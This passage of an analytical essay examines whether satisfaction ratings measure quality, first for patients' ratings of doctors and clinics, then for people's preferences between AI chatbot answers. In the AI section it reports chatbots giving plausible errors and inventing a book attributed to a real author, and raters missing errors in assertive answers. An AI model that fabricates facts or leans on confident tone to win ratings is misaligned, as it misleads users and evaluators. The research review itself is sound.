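| Slider from 0 to 100, no numbers | 59 | 12% | 20 |

The slider without numbers did best. Hiding the numbers may have stopped people from aiming for 100, but the groups were small and the two sliders also seem to have had different labels. Sliders don't reliably prevent scores from bunching at the top, either. In *The validation of the visual analogue scale for patient satisfaction*, a study of hip replacement patients, 42% marked exactly 100.

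A more elaborate remedy is a *Guttman scale*, a series of increasingly extreme statements that continues until the patient disagrees. In *Factors Associated With Patient Satisfaction Measured Using a Guttman-Type Scale*, Versluijs, Brown and colleagues (2021) tried one with 164 orthopaedic patients and analysed data from 155 of them. The first statement was "Today's visit was satisfactory." Patients who agreed got more favourable statements, and patients who disagreed would have got more negative ones. Nobody disagreed, so the negative statements went unused and the scale from 0 to 7 effectively ran from 4 to 7.

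The last statement was "Today's visit was more satisfying than I could have imagined." The researchers had worded it so strongly that few people would agree, but 38 percent did. It seems more likely that many of these patients read the statement as a way to say thank you than that they had expected very little.

Al Salman and colleagues combined a Guttman scale with an introduction that invited criticism. Their 161 patients also rated the visit on an ordinary scale from 0 to 10, and the order of the two scales was random. Converted to the same range, the Guttman scores averaged 8.2 and the ordinary ones 9.3, and the Guttman scores had about twice the standard deviation. The introduction had no detectable effect on the ordinary ratings, which averaged 9.4 when patients gave them after the Guttman questions and 9.3 when they gave them before. At least half of the patients gave an ordinary rating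 of 10. The researchers still found a notable ceiling effect on the Guttman scale and think patients were being generous, as people who know what it is like to be rated often are. If so, changing the answer options won't reduce the ceiling effect much.

Patients may also dislike scales that reduce bunching. In *Validation of the PREM-MSZ resulting in the PREM-Q8*, a study of an outpatient questionnaire, most participants preferred a 1-to-10 scale to an unbalanced one, although the 1-to-10 scale tends to produce more scores at the top.

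### Why more spread isn't enough

Scores can bunch less at the top of the scale without becoming more informative. Suppose every patient who was going to give a 10 tosses a coin and gives an 8 if it lands heads. About half of the 10s disappear and the ratings look more varied, but they contain less information about care.

Redesigning a scale can also move the bunching to a different answer. On the five-point scale that Kleiss and colleagues tested, only 20% of patients chose the top answer, but at least half chose the next one down, "Exceptionally helpful visit". A clinic would have nearly as much trouble telling those patients apart as if they had all chosen the top answer.

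Extreme statements may introduce differences in scores that have nothing to do with the visit. In the study by Versluijs and colleagues, patients with a master's degree had about one-sixth the odds of reaching the top two scores compared with patients who had no more than a high-school education. Those with a master's degree may have been less satisfied, or may have taken "more satisfying than I could have imagined" more literally. The researchers warn that the association may be a fluke.

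One way to check a satisfaction scale is to see whether it agrees with another scale given to the same patients. *Factors Associated With Patient Satisfaction Measured Using an Iterative Scale* (2023) found a correlation of only 0.27 between two satisfaction scales. The Swiss study found a correlation of 0.32 between patients' two answers about doctors' explanations. These figures are not evidence that either scale was valid, but they also don't prove that the scales measured different things, because correlations weaken when scores bunch at the top.

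The Swiss researchers did find that answers to the five questions were more consistent with each other on the longer scale. Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people's answers to different questions rise and fall together, was 0.89 for the 0-to-10 scale and 0.77 for the labelled answers. The longer scale may have captured satisfaction better, or it may have picked up more of people's rating habits, since some habitually give 10s and others 8s.

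In the trial by Kleiss and colleagues, Net Promoter Scores ranged from 16 to 67 across the scales. This score, which companies use to measure customer loyalty, is the percentage of people who give a 9 or 10 minus the percentage who give 0 to 6. The researchers had assigned patients to the scales at random, so most of the difference presumably came from the scales. A clinic could raise its score by dozens of points by switching forms. As Kleiss and colleagues point out, the scales with less bunching also tend to give lower scores, so a clinic that wants to look good has a reason to keep a scale on which ratings bunch at the top.

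To show that a new scale is better, researchers would need to find that its extra distinctions agree with other evidence, such as which patients came back or what an observer saw during the visit. The redesign trials didn't test this.

### Counting dissatisfied patients

Another response is to stop trying to distinguish good from excellent. Pedersen and colleagues argue that for many purposes, health services should look for dissatisfied patients and try to reduce their number. Researchers have mostly focused on satisfaction instead. In February 2026, a search of the medical database PubMed found 60,527 records that mentioned patient satisfaction and 1,491 that mentioned dissatisfaction.

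The main argument is that dissatisfaction is more informative than satisfaction. A dissatisfied patient is a sign that something went wrong between the patient and the service, even if it was only a failure to explain a sensible decision. But patients may say they are satisfied even when some things could have gone better. In the interviews with 976 discharged patients, for example, 45% suggested improvements. Pedersen and colleagues also report that adding an open question to a routine questionnaire can get suggestions from a third of patients, even when overall satisfaction is high. Dissatisfied patients also tend to give more concrete reasons, and there are fewer of them to interview.

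An average score can also rise while more people are unhappy. Suppose 90 patients rate a clinic 8 and 10 rate it 4, for an average of 7.6. A year later, 85 rate it 9 and 15 rate it 4. The average has risen to 8.25, but five more patients are unhappy. If unhappy patients are the ones who abandon treatment, the clinic may be doing more harm despite its higher score.

Pedersen and colleagues want researchers to establish cut-offs for *pernicious* dissatisfaction, meaning dissatisfaction that has consequences such as a loss of trust or a reluctance to seek care again, and to report how many patients pass them. Nobody has established such cut-offs yet. It is unclear whether dissatisfaction is just the low end of satisfaction or something separate with its own causes. If it is separate, a low score on a satisfaction survey might be a poor way to find it. Pedersen and colleagues describe several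 of their proposals as speculative.

Counting dissatisfied patients also has weaknesses. The count misses patients who hide complaints out of gratitude or fear. It can also rise when care improves, for example when a clinic stops overprescribing painkillers. And very low marks are rare. If 2% of a doctor's patients are very unhappy, a batch of 50 questionnaires has a 36% chance of including none of them. The count would work better for a whole hospital, or with a looser definition of dissatisfaction.

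Pedersen and colleagues also answer critics of satisfaction surveys by arguing that a ceiling matters only if the purpose is to tell high levels of satisfaction apart. A public health service that wants to find clinics where patients are unhappy can ignore it. With the same top box as before, hospitals with average satisfaction of −0.5 and 0 would score 30.9% and 50%, a gap of 19 points, which supports their argument. In the study of the PREM-Q8 questionnaire, the ceiling was largely confined to "promoters", the most favourable raters, and there was none among "detractors".

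Private clinics that compete for patients want to tell good care from excellent care, and so does anyone who ranks hospitals or pays them according to rank. For these uses, scores that bunch at the top are a serious problem. A payer could avoid it by rewarding every hospital above an acceptable standard equally.

### Ties between AI answers

Choosing between two AI answers involves no maximum score. People can still compare two answers that would both get 10 out of 10, and a better answer can always beat the current best, which is an advantage as models improve.

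Comparing two models produces a similar ceiling if one is much stronger than the other. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward lead of 3.9 gives a 98% chance of winning and a lead of 4.6 gives 99%, so a large improvement in the stronger model would barely change its win rate. Developers can avoid this by comparing models of similar strength, but raters will then more often see no difference between them.

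*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) presents HUMAINE, a project in which people in the US and UK talked to two anonymous chatbots at once and could declare a tie. They did so about 10% of the time when asked for an overall winner, but 65% of the time for trust, ethics and safety.

To handle ties, Petrova and colleagues extend the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A wins) = exp(η) / Z

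P(tie) = ν / Z

P(B wins) = exp(−η) / Z

Here η is A's advantage (half the difference in reward in the original formula), ν is how readily people declare ties on that question, and Z is the sum exp(η) + exp(−η) + ν, which makes the three probabilities add up to 1. Frequent ties leave fewer decisive comparisons to learn from. If equal models tie 65% of the time, ν is about 3.7, and an advantage of η = 1 gives A 40% wins, 55% ties and 5% losses. If equal models tie only 10% of the time, the same advantage gives A 82% wins, 7% ties and 11% losses.

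The formula doesn't distinguish between the reasons for a tie. The two chatbots may be equally trustworthy. The rater may notice a difference, such as more warnings from one chatbot, but not care about it. Or the rater may be unable to judge, because the conversation never tested either chatbot's honesty or safety. Petrova and colleagues consider both the first and the third explanations, but lean towards the third, that ordinary conversations often don't reveal these qualities. That is plausible, since 71.5% of the conversations were requests for information, and a person who asks for a fact usually can't tell whether a confident answer is reliable.

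A developer who takes these ties to mean the models are equal could conclude that they are equally safe when nobody has tested their safety. Separate answers for "equally good", "equally bad" and "can't tell" would help, as would conversations about risky subjects, which Petrova and colleagues recommend. If most raters still chose a tie after seeing both models respond to a request for dangerous medical advice, equal safety would be a more convincing explanation for the ties.

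The low rate of ties for the overall winner isn't evidence of validity either, though Petrova and colleagues see it as a strong, decisive signal. If 65% of comparisons were ties on trust and only 10% were ties overall, then in at least 55% of comparisons people picked an overall winner without seeing any difference in trust, ethics or safety. Other qualities must have decided those choices. Communication style had far fewer ties, at 17–20% depending on the rater's age. People can also prefer one of several identical things, as shoppers did with identical pairs of stockings.

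For the same reason, declaring more ties isn't necessarily a fault. Ties for overall winner rose from 9.7% among people aged 18 to 34 to 12.5% among those aged 55 and over. Petrova and colleagues describe this as a rise in indecisiveness, but older raters may equally have been more careful not to invent a difference.

Comparisons also don't measure absolute quality, whether or not they allow ties. A tie can mean that both answers were excellent or that both were useless. HUMAINE's leaderboard scores each of 28 models by its expected points from one comparison with each other model, with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie. The average is always 13.5, however good or bad the models are. If every model became twice as helpful, or began to give dangerous advice equally often, the scores could stay the same. To detect such a change, a developer has to check the answers against an outside standard or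 ask people to rate them on a scale, but scale ratings bring back the problem of scores bunching at the top.

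## Whether satisfied patients receive better care

Health researchers have compared patients' ratings with other evidence, including medical records, trained observers' assessments, death registers and counts of unnecessary treatment. None of these covers every aspect of good care, but unlike a second questionnaire, they don't depend on the patient's judgement.

### Medical records

*Patients' global ratings of their health care* (2006), a study led by the physician John Chang, followed 236 people aged 65 or over whose health was at risk of declining. All belonged to one of two US managed-care plans, insurers that also organise their members' care. The researchers used medical records and interviews to score 13 months of each person's care on 207 quality indicators for 22 conditions, including pneumonia, heart disease and incontinence. They then looked at each person's overall rating of their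 care.

RAND (2006), the research organisation behind the study, announced that patients rated their care 9 out of 10 on average but received recommended care only 55% of the time. This doesn't show that the ratings were invalid, because the two figures are on different scales and the patients with the best care could still have given the highest ratings. A better test is whether ratings rose with technical quality, and the study found no significant association between the two. Patients who reported better communication did give higher overall ratings. A sample of 236 could have missed a weak link with technical quality, especially with so many ratings near the top of the scale.

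British health services were also relying more on patients' opinions. Every NHS trust in England had been required to survey its patients each year since 2002 (Coulter, 2006, *Can patients assess the quality of health care?*). *Patients' own assessments of quality of primary care* (Rao, Clarke and colleagues, 2006) tested whether older patients could judge their GPs' technical skill. At 18 practices in and around Basildon, in south-east England, 3,487 people aged 65 or over filled in a questionnaire. One section covered technical matters, such as whether the doctor made the right diagnosis and prescribed the right treatment. Research nurses checked the practices' records to see how many patients had a recent blood pressure reading, how many of those with high blood pressure had it under control, and how many had received a flu vaccination.

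The practices differed a great deal. The share of patients with controlled blood pressure ranged from 39% to 79%, and the share with a flu vaccination from 16% to 63%. Patients' ratings of technical quality hardly reflected these differences. The correlations below are for 17 practices, because the researchers set aside one with an unusual score:

| Compared with patients' rating of technical quality | Source | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
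|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' interpersonal skills | Same questionnaire | 0.88 | 0.69 to 0.95 |
| Trust in doctors | Same questionnaire | 0.87 | 0.69 to 0.95 |
| Doctors' communication | Same questionnaire | 0.85 | 0.64 to 0.94 |
| High blood pressure controlled | Records | 0.30 | −0.19 to 0.67 |
| Blood pressure measured | Records | 0.22 | −0.28 to 0.62 |
| Flu vaccination | Records | −0.05 | −0.50 to 0.43 |

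This looks like a halo effect, in which patients who liked and trusted their doctors assumed they were also good at medicine. Shared rating habits probably explain some of the difference between the top and bottom halves of the table, because all the scores in the top half come from one questionnaire. The confidence intervals for the records are also very wide. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of 17 practices would detect it only about one time in five. The results are therefore only weak evidence that patients' ratings and audits are unrelated, although they are strong evidence that ratings can't replace an audit.

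The records didn't agree well with each other either. Practices that measured blood pressure more often tended to control it better (a correlation of 0.52), but they were no more likely to vaccinate their patients (−0.08). Because blood pressure measurement and vaccination were nearly unrelated, no score could have a correlation above about 0.68 with both. Technical quality may be several different things, and a practice may be good at one and bad at another.

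Rao and colleagues thought it unlikely that the patients were right and the records misleading, partly because interviews with people who had gone through the same questionnaire suggested that few knew enough about their illnesses or the alternative treatments to judge. They also cite a study of 106 people with type 2 diabetes, in which those who gave their practice higher overall scores had somewhat better control of their blood sugar. The correlation with blood sugar control was 0.27 for the overall score but only 0.13 for the technical questions. Asking patients directly about technical quality seems to have produced a worse measure of it than asking about their care in general.

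Campbell and colleagues left technical care out of the GP Patient Survey. They thought other mechanisms, such as the quality framework in GPs' contracts, were better suited to assessing it.

Medical records contain only what someone wrote down, so researchers can also watch consultations or send in *standardised patients*, people trained to act out a case for which the researchers already know the correct treatment. *Comparing the use of direct observation, standardized patients and exit interviews*, a systematic review of studies in low- and middle-income countries, found that no single method was better than the others for assessing technical quality.

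### Trained observers

Communication ought to be easier for patients to judge than diagnosis. In *Rating Communication in GP Consultations*, Burt, Abel and colleagues (2016) tested this by filming consultations at 13 English practices that had scored badly for communication in the national survey. Immediately afterwards, each patient answered seven questions from that survey, such as how good the doctor was at listening, and the researchers converted the answers to a score from 0 to 100. They chose 56 of the films, half of them from patients who had rated at least one aspect of the doctor's communication as less than good.

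Four doctors with experience of teaching communication watched all 56 films and scored each from 0 to 10, using a scale with 12 parts such as gathering information and building a relationship. The doctors gave much lower scores than the patients did. Their median score was 4.3 and their highest was 6.8, while the patients' median was 91 out of 100, and 21 of the 56 patients gave a perfect score.

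The correlation between patients' and observers' scores was 0.29, or 0.33 after correcting for disagreement among the observers. Most of the mismatch came from patients giving high scores to consultations that the observers ranked low. Of the 18 patients whose consultations were in the observers' top third, 15 gave a score of at least 75, but so did 8 of the 19 whose consultations were in the bottom third.

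The mismatch is probably larger in ordinary practice, because the researchers chose many consultations with low patient ratings. Nationally, 94% of patients answered "good" or "very good" to every question about the GP's communication. If 6% of ratings were under 75, and patient and observer ratings were otherwise related as they were in the films, patients would give a score under 75 to only about 16% of the consultations that observers judged this poor, compared with 58% in the study.

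Burt and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that some patients notice poor communication but are reluctant to say so. This fits the interviews with mental health patients who excused bad experiences. Or patients and observers may have been judging different things. The observers assessed how well the doctor followed professional advice on communication, while the patients assessed how the conversation had affected them. A GP who has known someone for ten years may skip steps that an observer expects, and the patient may not miss them.

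The researchers acknowledge that the observers weren't a gold standard. The observers were doctors who teach communication professionally, but they disagreed quite a lot about what they saw. Based on the variation the researchers report, reliability was about 0.46 for a single observer's score and 0.77 for the average of four.

### One patient and many

The average of many patients' ratings could identify doctors who communicate well even though the correlation for single consultations is only 0.29. If the 6% of variation between clinicians in the Utah study came entirely from differences in skill, one patient's score would have a correlation of only 0.24 with the clinician's skill (the square root of 0.06), but the average of 50 patients' scores would have a correlation of 0.87.

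Burt and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of 100 doctors. The correlation between patients' and observers' scores was weak with one rating per doctor but 0.97 with 30. They conclude that averages can be trusted for comparing doctors, although a high average doesn't prove that a doctor communicates well in absolute terms.

The simulation can't support the first conclusion by itself. It gave equally skilled doctors equally generous patients, so averaging was bound to remove the differences in generosity. Real doctors have different patients, and averaging doesn't remove a lasting difference in generosity like the one between Northtown and Southtown. To test that conclusion properly, researchers would need to film many consultations for each doctor and compare the averages.

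### Higher satisfaction and more deaths

The study most often cited against satisfaction scores compared them with deaths. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) analysed a national US survey of 51,946 adults who had visited a doctor or clinic in the previous year. The satisfaction score combined five answers. Four were about how often doctors and other staff listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with the patient. The fifth rated all the person's care from 0 to 10. Although the researchers call the result satisfaction, it consists mostly of patients' reports of their experiences with communication.

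They divided people into four groups by score and compared their use of care in the following year. For 36,428 of them, they also had death records covering an average of 3.9 years. The table compares the most satisfied quarter with the least satisfied:

| Outcome | Difference in the most satisfied quarter | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of an emergency department visit | 8% lower | 16% lower to no difference |
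| Odds of a hospital admission | 12% higher | 2% to 23% higher |
| Total spending on care | 8.8% higher | 1.6% to 16.6% higher |
| Spending on prescription drugs | 9.1% higher | 2.3% to 16.4% higher |
| Risk of death | 26% higher | 5% to 53% higher |

These figures allow for differences in age, income, insurance, smoking, health, earlier use of care and other factors. The hazard ratio for death is 1.26, meaning that at any given time the most satisfied people died at 1.26 times the rate of the least satisfied. About 1 in 100 people in the sample died each year. If 9 in 1,000 of the least satisfied died in a year, the estimate implies that about 11 in 1,000 of the most satisfied did.

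Fenton and colleagues suggest that unnecessary treatment might be responsible. Patients often ask for tests and drugs with little medical benefit, doctors often agree, and patients who get what they asked for tend to be more satisfied. Some then suffer side effects or complications. The researchers don't claim to have proved this, and they advise caution in interpreting the results.

They also considered an alternative explanation, that very ill people depend more on their doctors and so rate them more highly. Two results seem to count against it. The most satisfied people reported better physical and mental health than the least satisfied, and when the researchers excluded 5,754 of the sickest people, the hazard ratio rose from 1.26 to 1.44.

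### Illness as an explanation

Those results weaken the alternative explanation but don't rule it out. The researchers identified the sickest people by self-rated health and a count of eight chronic diseases that didn't include cancer. Someone with advanced cancer who described their health as "fair" could have stayed in the sample. Among people who were similar on the other measures, those who rated their health as poor also had 33% higher odds of being in the most satisfied quarter than those who rated it as excellent.

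Suppose that a serious condition the study didn't measure triples the risk of death, and that 10% of the least satisfied people have it. To explain the whole 26% difference in the risk of death, about 26% of the most satisfied would need to have it too, which is a large imbalance. But if 13% of them had it, the lower end of the confidence interval would fall to no difference. A small imbalance could therefore make the finding inconclusive without fully explaining it.

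The size of the effect is hard to explain by overtreatment. In the study, satisfaction raised the number of people admitted to hospital in the next year by about 10 in every 1,000, if at all. There were roughly 2 extra deaths per 1,000 people a year. If hospital treatment were the only cause, there would be about one death for every four or five extra people admitted, which is far too many for mostly optional care. Drugs and outpatient procedures could account for some of the deaths, but the increase in spending on them was modest.

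The risk of death also did not rise steadily with satisfaction. Compared with the least satisfied quarter of patients, it was 8% higher in the second quarter, 2% higher in the third and 26% higher in the fourth, and only the last figure was statistically significant. If pleasing patients increased their risk of death, we might expect a steadier rise.

In a survey of 402,593 members of private Medicare plans, the 12,102 who died within a year of answering reported slightly better experiences of getting care than the other members. A year is little time for the effects of needless treatment to build up, so the more likely reason is that doctors and clinics make more effort for seriously ill people.

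Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues (2019), including three of the four original researchers, returned to the question with a larger sample in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample*. They acknowledge that the first study had few deaths and wide confidence intervals, and that critics suspected it had adjusted too little for illness. The first study also measured satisfaction only once, and over half of the deaths came more than two years later, when the patient might have had a different doctor or a different opinion.

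Even a real link between one patient's satisfaction and the same patient's risk of death wouldn't mean that highly rated doctors are more dangerous. Imagine two doctors who each have 50 seriously ill patients and 50 healthier ones. Both spend more time with the ill patients, who give higher ratings as a result:

| | Ill patients | Healthier patients | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | Average rating 9.5, 8 deaths | Average rating 8.5, 1 death | Average rating 9.0, 9 deaths |
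| Doctor B | Average rating 9.0, 10 deaths | Average rating 8.0, 1 death | Average rating 8.5, 11 deaths |

Among each doctor's patients, those who give higher ratings are more likely to die, but Doctor A has the higher average rating and fewer deaths. A researcher who pooled all 200 patients without knowing who was ill would conclude that satisfaction is dangerous. A patient choosing between the two doctors should still choose the one with the better ratings.

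Illness is a *confounder* here, a third factor that affects both the ratings and the deaths. Confounding can also make ratings look like a better measure of care than they are. If cheerful people rate both their doctors and their own recovery generously, highly rated doctors will appear to improve health even when they have only attracted cheerful patients. In *Are Patients' Ratings of Their Physicians Related to Health Outcomes?*, Franks, Fiscella and colleagues (2005) pointed out that researchers had not examined such confounding carefully, although many had reported links between doctors' manner and patients' outcomes.

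### Unnecessary care

Researchers can reduce this confounding by measuring ratings in one group of a doctor's patients and treatment in another. Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues did this for 100,743 primary care professionals in the US in *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* (2021), mostly to find out whether needless treatment leads to better ratings.

They used insurance claims from a random 20% of people in traditional Medicare, an average of 258 patients for each professional. They counted how often these patients received eight services that usually don't help the people who get them, such as scans for ordinary back pain and prostate cancer tests for men aged 75 or over. Of the men in that age group with no history of prostate cancer, 42% had the test in a given year. They then ranked the professionals by how much of this *low-value care* their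 patients received, after adjusting for the patients' health and other characteristics.

The ratings came from a separate and much smaller CAHPS survey, and few people were in both samples. Because the data rarely included both a patient's rating and that same patient's treatment, patients who were ill or who liked having tests could hardly have created a link between the two measures.

The table compares the tenth of professionals whose patients received the least low-value care with the tenth whose patients received the most. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 10:

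| What patients rated or reported | Least low-value care | Most low-value care |
|---|---|---|
| Overall health care | 9.16 | 9.13 |
| Personal doctor | 9.47 | 9.47 |
| Doctor's communication | 9.55 | 9.49 |
| Prompt routine appointments | 8.59 | 8.58 |
| Prompt urgent care | 8.93 | 8.96 |
| Appointments that started on time | 6.54 | 6.09 |

Except on waiting times, no two of the ten groups differed by more than 0.058 points on any measure. Some of these differences were statistically significant because the sample was very large, but they were too small to matter. Professionals whose patients received the most unnecessary care ran late more often. Sanghavi and colleagues suggest that disorganised or overstretched practices may order a test when a longer conversation would have been more useful.

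A ceiling effect probably compressed these scores, since most of the averages were close to 9 or above. But it can't easily explain why patients with more low-value care rated their care overall slightly lower, when Fenton's explanation predicts higher ratings. A more serious objection is that patients may choose doctors whose habits suit them, so those who want many tests and those who want few could both be content.

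The study also doesn't show that a patient who asks for a scan is just as happy without it. Suppose that refusing a request lowers that patient's rating by a full point, and that a doctor refuses 3 patients in 100. The doctor's average falls by only 0.03, which would be hard to notice among the differences in the table. Refusals may well annoy the people refused and still do almost nothing to a doctor's score. (Doctors may give in anyway if they believe that their pay depends on it.)

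In Sanghavi's results, patients neither rewarded nor penalised unnecessary care in their ratings. That is reassuring for doctors who want to avoid wasteful treatment, but less so for anyone who hoped to use ratings to detect it. The researchers suggest that patients may be unable to tell which services are worthwhile, and the comparisons with medical records imply the same.

### The favourable evidence

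Reviews of many studies are more favorable to ratings than these examples. In *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality*, Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues (2014) concluded that better patient experiences are associated with closer adherence to recommended treatment, better clinical outcomes, safer hospitals and less use of health care. The last finding conflicts with the extra admissions and spending reported in *The Cost of Satisfaction*.

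The best-known review, from 2013, covered 55 studies and found consistent positive associations between patients' experiences, their safety and the effectiveness of their treatment. The associations held across many diseases and types of service, and for both objectively measured and patient-rated outcomes. But the reviewers reported only "some evidence" of a link between patients' experiences and technical quality or adverse events.

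A newer systematic review reached a more cautious conclusion. Picker, a British charity that runs patient surveys, reports in *New systematic review explores link between patient experience and patient safety* that 30 studies published between 2000 and 2023 suggest positive links between experience and safety, though not all of them agree. The review found little research on primary care or mental health. The relationship may also vary between groups of patients. *Healthcare Experiences Are Associated with Colorectal Cancer Mortality*, a study of 5,135 Americans, found a link between patients' experiences and deaths only in some racial groups.

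Ratings and outcomes could be linked in several ways. Patients who trust a nurse may be more willing to mention that a tablet looks different from yesterday's, and so prevent an error. Patients who suffer an error may give lower ratings because of it. Or a well-run hospital may be both kinder and safer, without either quality causing the other. Ratings would help someone choose a hospital under any of these explanations, but a manager who trained staff to be friendlier would improve safety only under the first.

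A count of positive studies doesn't show how strong the links are. Correlations of 0.1 and 0.6 are both positive, but only the second would let a hospital judge its safety from its survey results. Many of the studies also have the same weakness as Fenton's, because the ratings and outcomes come from the same patients. It would be inconsistent to dismiss the link with deaths for that reason but accept every favourable result with the same design.

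### Communication as part of quality

There is good evidence for much of the claim that ratings don't measure technical quality. Critics sometimes conclude from this that ratings don't measure anything important, but that would follow only if communication and respect were unimportant.

Doctors rely on what patients tell them, and a patient who feels rushed may leave out an important symptom. Treatment at home also depends on the patient understanding what to take and why. Burt and colleagues cite research linking good communication with closer adherence to treatment, higher uptake of cancer screening, better blood pressure control and a lower risk of serious medical error. These findings are mostly observational, so confounding is a problem here too.

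Related evidence comes from studies of patients who keep seeing the same doctor. *Personal GP continuity improves healthcare outcomes in primary care populations*, a systematic review, found four studies of deaths, covering 5.6 million patients. It concluded with moderate certainty that better continuity probably reduces premature deaths by 10–15%. None of this involved ratings, and people who stay with one GP for many years may have more settled lives in other ways. Still, it is some evidence that the relationship between doctor and patient affects health as well as how pleasant care is.

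Communication would be part of good care even if it had no effect on survival. A patient choosing between surgery and waiting needs to understand both options, and a frightened patient needs someone to take the fear seriously.

It is uncertain how well ratings measure communication. The link between communication and overall ratings in Chang's study could partly be a halo effect, since Fiscella, Franks and colleagues (2007) note that patients tend to rate their doctors as a whole. The comparison with filmed consultations avoids this problem, but the correlation there was only 0.29 for individual patients.

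Researchers can at least ask patients about things patients are in a position to know. *Evaluating Primary Health Care Performance from User Perspective in China* (Wang, Haggerty and colleagues, 2019) examined 65 studies in which Chinese researchers had written their own questionnaires. Patients rated the technical skill of staff in 68% of the studies and the medical equipment in 66%, though a researcher could have checked the equipment by visiting the clinic. Only 12% of the studies included a question about respect, and 6% included one about the doctor's listening and patience.

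Technical and interpersonal scores will sometimes conflict. In *Balancing patient priorities for technical and interactional aspects of care*, Mulder and Sunderji (2019) ask what we can say about the quality of a provider who does well on one and badly on the other, and call the question unanswerable. That may be true if the answer has to be a single grade. They propose weighting the measures by how much each matters to patients, which gives a single grade but lets a practice offset poor blood pressure control with high interpersonal scores. Separate scores would show the practice what to improve and help patients with high blood pressure decide to go elsewhere.

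## Whether the AI answers people prefer are better answers

Researchers compared patients' ratings with medical records, trained observers' assessments and death registers. AI answers have a rough equivalent of each. Someone can check an answer's facts, ask an expert to judge it, or find out what happened to the person who followed its advice, though none of these methods works for every answer.

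### Checked facts

Factual accuracy is the clearest standard, but it applies to fewer answers than one might expect. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked 50 chatbot conversations and found only 12 answers that made factual claims. Most of the others dealt with recommendations, feelings, or general questions about politics and morals. Nine of the 12 contained at least one error, usually a plausible one, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book attributed to a real author. In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes. But one user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the chatbot until it made something up. Twelve answers are too few to show how often people choose the less accurate option.

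Researchers knew by 2023 that annotators miss factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of annotators score answers for overall quality and another mark specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's overall score the most, and a factual error lowered it much less. The researchers then instructed the models to sound either assertive or unsure, without telling the annotators, and checked some of the answers for errors themselves. Annotators missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. The unsure answers contained fewer errors than ordinary ones, probably because they were shorter, but annotators thought they contained more.

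Medical advice is a more serious test because people may act on it. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3, an early language model, to answer 150 questions that patients had sent to a telemedicine website. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate. Then 96 members of the public each rated ten answers without being told who had written them. The answers were a mix of accurate AI answers, inaccurate AI answers and answers from the website's doctors.

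| Public's opinion | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness, from 1 to 5 | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Completeness and satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice, from 1 to 5 | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

People rated the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, which Shekar and colleagues consider dangerous. But the doctors' answers are a poor benchmark for accuracy. Six other physicians compared the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing who had written them, and found no significant difference in accuracy. The public also found the doctors' answers harder to understand, which may be why those answers were rated lower.

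The two AI columns make a better comparison. Accurate answers scored higher on every row, so the ratings carried a little information about accuracy. The gap in trustworthiness was 0.20 points, about a fifth of the standard deviation of the ratings. A developer who kept the more trusted of two such answers would keep the accurate one only slightly more often than by chance.

Some of the "inaccurate" answers may not have been wrong. An answer fell into that group if, for example, three physicians marked its accuracy "maybe" and the fourth marked it "yes". These physicians also seem to have known that an AI wrote the answers, and in the study, physicians gave AI answers lower marks when they knew the source. If the inaccurate group included some good answers, the public was better at judging accuracy than it appears from the table. The participants were also only imagining that they were the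 patient. Someone with the condition might know more about it or be too worried to judge well.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) compared how ten laypeople and five physicians rated newer models' answers to patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy and lowest for potential harm, while the laypeople rated all the models favourably. Results were mixed when comparing answers from the same model. Laypeople put more trust in the Gemini answers that physicians considered more accurate, but they found ChatGPT's more accurate and complete answers harder to understand. With so few raters, either pattern could be due to chance. But the details that make a medical answer complete may also make it harder to follow, and laypeople may notice only the difficulty.

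### Expert judgement

Experts can notice errors that laypeople miss, so developers often use their judgement as the standard for specialised answers. The result may depend on which experts they ask. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), eye doctors compared written responses to clinical cases from a medical AI system and from the doctors who had written up the cases, without knowing which were which. Residents, who are still in training, preferred the AI's response in 67% of comparisons. Fellows, who are more advanced, preferred it in 55%, and consultants, the most senior, in 36%.

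The consultants may have seen faults that the residents missed, or they may have preferred a style of writing that was familiar to them. The raters' more detailed marks don't show which explanation is right. As a group, they rated the AI's suggested investigations appropriate 88.7% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the case authors' suggestions, and the AI also led on the other four criteria. Yet they preferred its response overall in only 52.7% of comparisons. Either the criteria left out something important, or the raters gave them too little weight when choosing the better response overall.

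Experts and patients may also compare AI answers with different alternatives. *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), a study of AI advice for people with type 2 diabetes, found that patients compared the AI with having no information, while physicians compared it with adequate clinical care. An answer could help someone who has no doctor to ask and still be worse than a doctor's advice. The patients and physicians did not rate the same answers, so the study can't show how much their scores would differ.

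In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts agree when rating AI replies about mental health, where a bad answer can be fatal. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems such as psychosis, addiction and suicidal thoughts, and collected replies from four AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. Three psychiatrists scored all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors. The psychiatrists had detailed descriptions of each score, practised together for 90 minutes beforehand and did not know which model had written which reply.

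The psychiatrists agreed poorly on every factor. The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist's score ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. Agreement was highest on active listening (how well a reply reflected what the user had said) and lowest on boundaries (how clearly a reply set out the AI's limits).

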